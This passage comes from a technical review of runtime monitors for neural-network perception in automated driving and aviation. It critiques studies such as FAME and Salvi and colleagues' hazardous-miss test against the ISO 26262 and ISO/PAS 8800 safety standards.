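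The labels also limit the monitor to predicting how well the sign reader does on average in certain conditions, not whether it has misread the sign ahead. In the group labelled "normal driving", the sign reader may get up to 30% of signs wrong, and even a perfect monitor would raise no alarm. Vardal and colleagues assumed the 70% and 40% thresholds for the demonstration. They say that in practice the thresholds should come from the vehicle's safety analysis, and that changing them would change how many dangerous outputs the monitor misses.

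Under ISO/PAS 8800, a learned monitor like this one needs its own safety argument. The York process would supply part of that argument, because it links each alarm to a stated condition and a measured loss of accuracy. The developer would still need to test the monitor on signs, places and weather that were new to it.

### FAME and the claimed path to certification

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) make the boldest claim, describing their framework, FAME, as a "certifiable pathway" under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. FAME turns safety requirements into formal rules and generates a small program to check them while the car drives.

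Yang and Wang tested a monitor on a neural network that detected pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. The rule required any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult runs, the network broke the rule 31 times and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs. It used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network needed.

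The 93.5% measures how well the monitor checks its own rule, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure if the network broke that rule. In one of the 29 successes, the network's confidence in a pedestrian behind a mailbox fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames and then recovered. This broke the rule, but the network never lost the pedestrian. To estimate detection coverage, the researchers would have had to count the runs in which the car would have hit someone or at least braked too late.

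In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang regard this as a gap in the rules and propose a new rule that the network must not classify an actual pedestrian as a statue. This rule works for sorting recorded errors after someone has labelled them. On the road there are no labels, so a monitor could apply the rule only with another reliable source of information, such as a second sensor.

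The same problem affects pedestrians whom the network never detects. In another of the successes, glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected the loss because it had been tracking that person. If the network had classified the man in the hooded coat as background from the start, the monitor would have had nothing to track.

Yang and Wang's argument for ISO 26262 has two parts. First, they claim that the monitor provides the diagnostic coverage the standard expects of a safety mechanism. Even if the hardware grades applied to a network's errors, 29 successes in 31 trials support coverage of only about 81% with 95% confidence, below the 90% needed for the medium grade. Second, they use ASIL decomposition to pair a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor developed to ASIL B. The permitted split is B + B, so the network would also have to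 reach ASIL B. Each element must also satisfy the original requirement on its own, and a monitor that reads the network's output and misses confident misclassifications does not.

The evidence on false alarms is also limited. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of ordinary runs. If we assume each run lasted a minute, the 100 runs would amount to less than two hours of driving, far too little to test a false-alarm limit for emergency braking. Yang and Wang also give no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult runs in which the network kept to the rule.

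Part of the claim about ISO/PAS 8800 is more reasonable. FAME traces each rule to a safety goal, tests the rules with injected sensor faults, and records every violation for engineers to study. These activities fit the specification's traceability requirements and its provisions for the operation phase, and they are useful support for a safety case. But the article also promises "provable safety", while listing as a limitation that the monitor cannot protect against situations that no rule covers.

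### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Several of these monitors look for unusual conditions without determining whether the network is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) recommends judging monitors by the incorrect predictions they catch, and calls catching them out-of-model-scope detection. An input is outside the model's scope if the model gets it wrong, even if the input looks familiar.

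Researchers can score the same alarms by whether the monitor flags every image from outside the training distribution, or by whether it flags every image that the network gets wrong. In experiments on datasets that are popular in monitoring research, Guérin and colleagues found that very good results on the first test can give a false impression of safety.

An invented example shows how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose a network processes 1,000 images:

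| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar images | 882 | 18 |
| 100 unfamiliar images | 70 | 30 |

A perfect novelty detector flags all 100 unfamiliar images and nothing else. It catches 30 of the 48 errors, about 63%, and 70 of its 100 alarms are needless. A monitor that flagged 40 of the errors and raised no needless alarms would be far more useful, but it would score poorly as a novelty detector because it would flag at most 30 of the 100 unfamiliar images.

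The 18 errors on familiar images are realistic. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that classifiers often misclassify some of their own training data, which is in distribution by definition. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a 2021 benchmark in which most novelty-based monitors had high rates of both false alarms and missed failures once scored on the network's errors.

Novelty detection is still useful. In the example, an unfamiliar image is 15 times as likely to produce an error as a familiar one, so a developer has good reason to be cautious about it. But it is a mistake to quote the novelty score as detection coverage. For the residual risk calculation, the developer needs the 63% figure, and even that counts harmless errors along with dangerous ones.

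*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the features the network normally relies on are present in its internal representation, and discards the output if they are missing. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the network has not picked up those features, so the monitor might catch some confident errors that input checks and confidence scores miss. It would presumably not help when the features are present but the output is still wrong.

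### What evaluations usually measure

Most researchers test monitors on standard image collections. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers commonly test novelty detection by combining two datasets with different kinds of object and checking whether the monitor can tell them apart. To test changed conditions, they usually add artificial noise, blur or weather to the images. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they include only the changes that the researchers thought of.

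The usual scores are also far from what a safety case needs. One is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a monitor gives a bad input a higher alarm score than a good one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, although a car uses only one. Another is the share of bad inputs that the monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good ones. In a car, rejecting 5% of good inputs would set off a needless alarm every few seconds.

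Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, found that some researchers treat "unsafe" and "out of distribution" as the same thing and infer the system's safety from the detector's accuracy. Most studies examine how unfamiliar data affects the learned component, but few examine the resulting effect on the vehicle. Very few report running times, and even fewer report the worst case, which matters because an alarm that usually takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes a second may come too late to stop the car.

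A detector can also react to differences that don't matter to the task. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its uncertainty may rise sharply even though ceiling colour doesn't affect where it can drive.

The alternative is to run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and compare the outcomes. Ferreira and colleagues describe a few studies that did this in simulation. In one, on aircraft taxiing, a system with four different monitors prevented every runway departure that the neural network would otherwise have caused in the test. They also cite evidence that tests on recorded data give more optimistic results than tests in which the system drives, because some safety violations appear only when the system drives.

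### A test on hazardous misses

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, separated dangerous errors from harmless ones. Their monitor learns readable rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to missed objects. They tested it on real road images with a vehicle-detection network and compared it with three other learned monitors and one that raised alarms at random.

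The network missed at least one object in at least 40% of the images. Salvi and colleagues counted a miss as hazardous only if the missed object was a stopped car in the region ahead. Such misses occurred in about 0.5% of the images. The next table converts their published rates into shares.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
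| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 0% | 3% |

None of the monitors clearly did better than chance. A monitor that rejects 40% of images at random will catch about 40% of the hazardous misses. The neural network caught the most hazardous misses, but it also rejected more than three quarters of all images. The new monitor rejected few images and caught no hazardous misses.

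The abstract nevertheless reports a larger increase in safety than existing monitors provide. Salvi and colleagues explain the zero by saying they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, so there was little left to gain. This explanation is fair, but it means the choice of ODD reduced the risk and the monitor added nothing measurable.

The test included only about a dozen hazardous misses, and the published rates are not fully consistent. Every monitor should have faced the same hazardous misses, yet the rates add up to between 0.38% and 0.57% of the images, depending on the monitor. The test therefore cannot rank the monitors, but it does show how much the results change when researchers count only the errors that could cause a crash.

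Salvi and colleagues also built a safety case around the detector. They assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and that every missed one leads to a crash. With a miss rate of 23%, this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at ten frames a second, which is an unacceptable rate. Assuming that every miss leads to a crash is deliberately pessimistic, because they say a crash requires the detector to miss the same car in 14 consecutive frames. A realistic estimate would require measuring how often that happens, which is impossible with single images.

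### From prototype to product

The monitors from DLR, NASA, York, FAME and Salvi and colleagues are research prototypes, so none of them shows that a regulator has granted credit for monitoring. Daedalean's traffic detector is closer to the market. Cima and colleagues describe the company's visual awareness system as "on a path to certification" and mention partnerships with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne. Approval would show that the monitor had received credit only if the published reasons made clear that the regulator had relied on it and not just on the pilot or a conventional backup.

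All these projects face the same obstacle. To certify a perception component together with its monitor, a developer has to establish how perception errors affect the safety of the whole system. Ferreira and colleagues call this "an unsolved problem".
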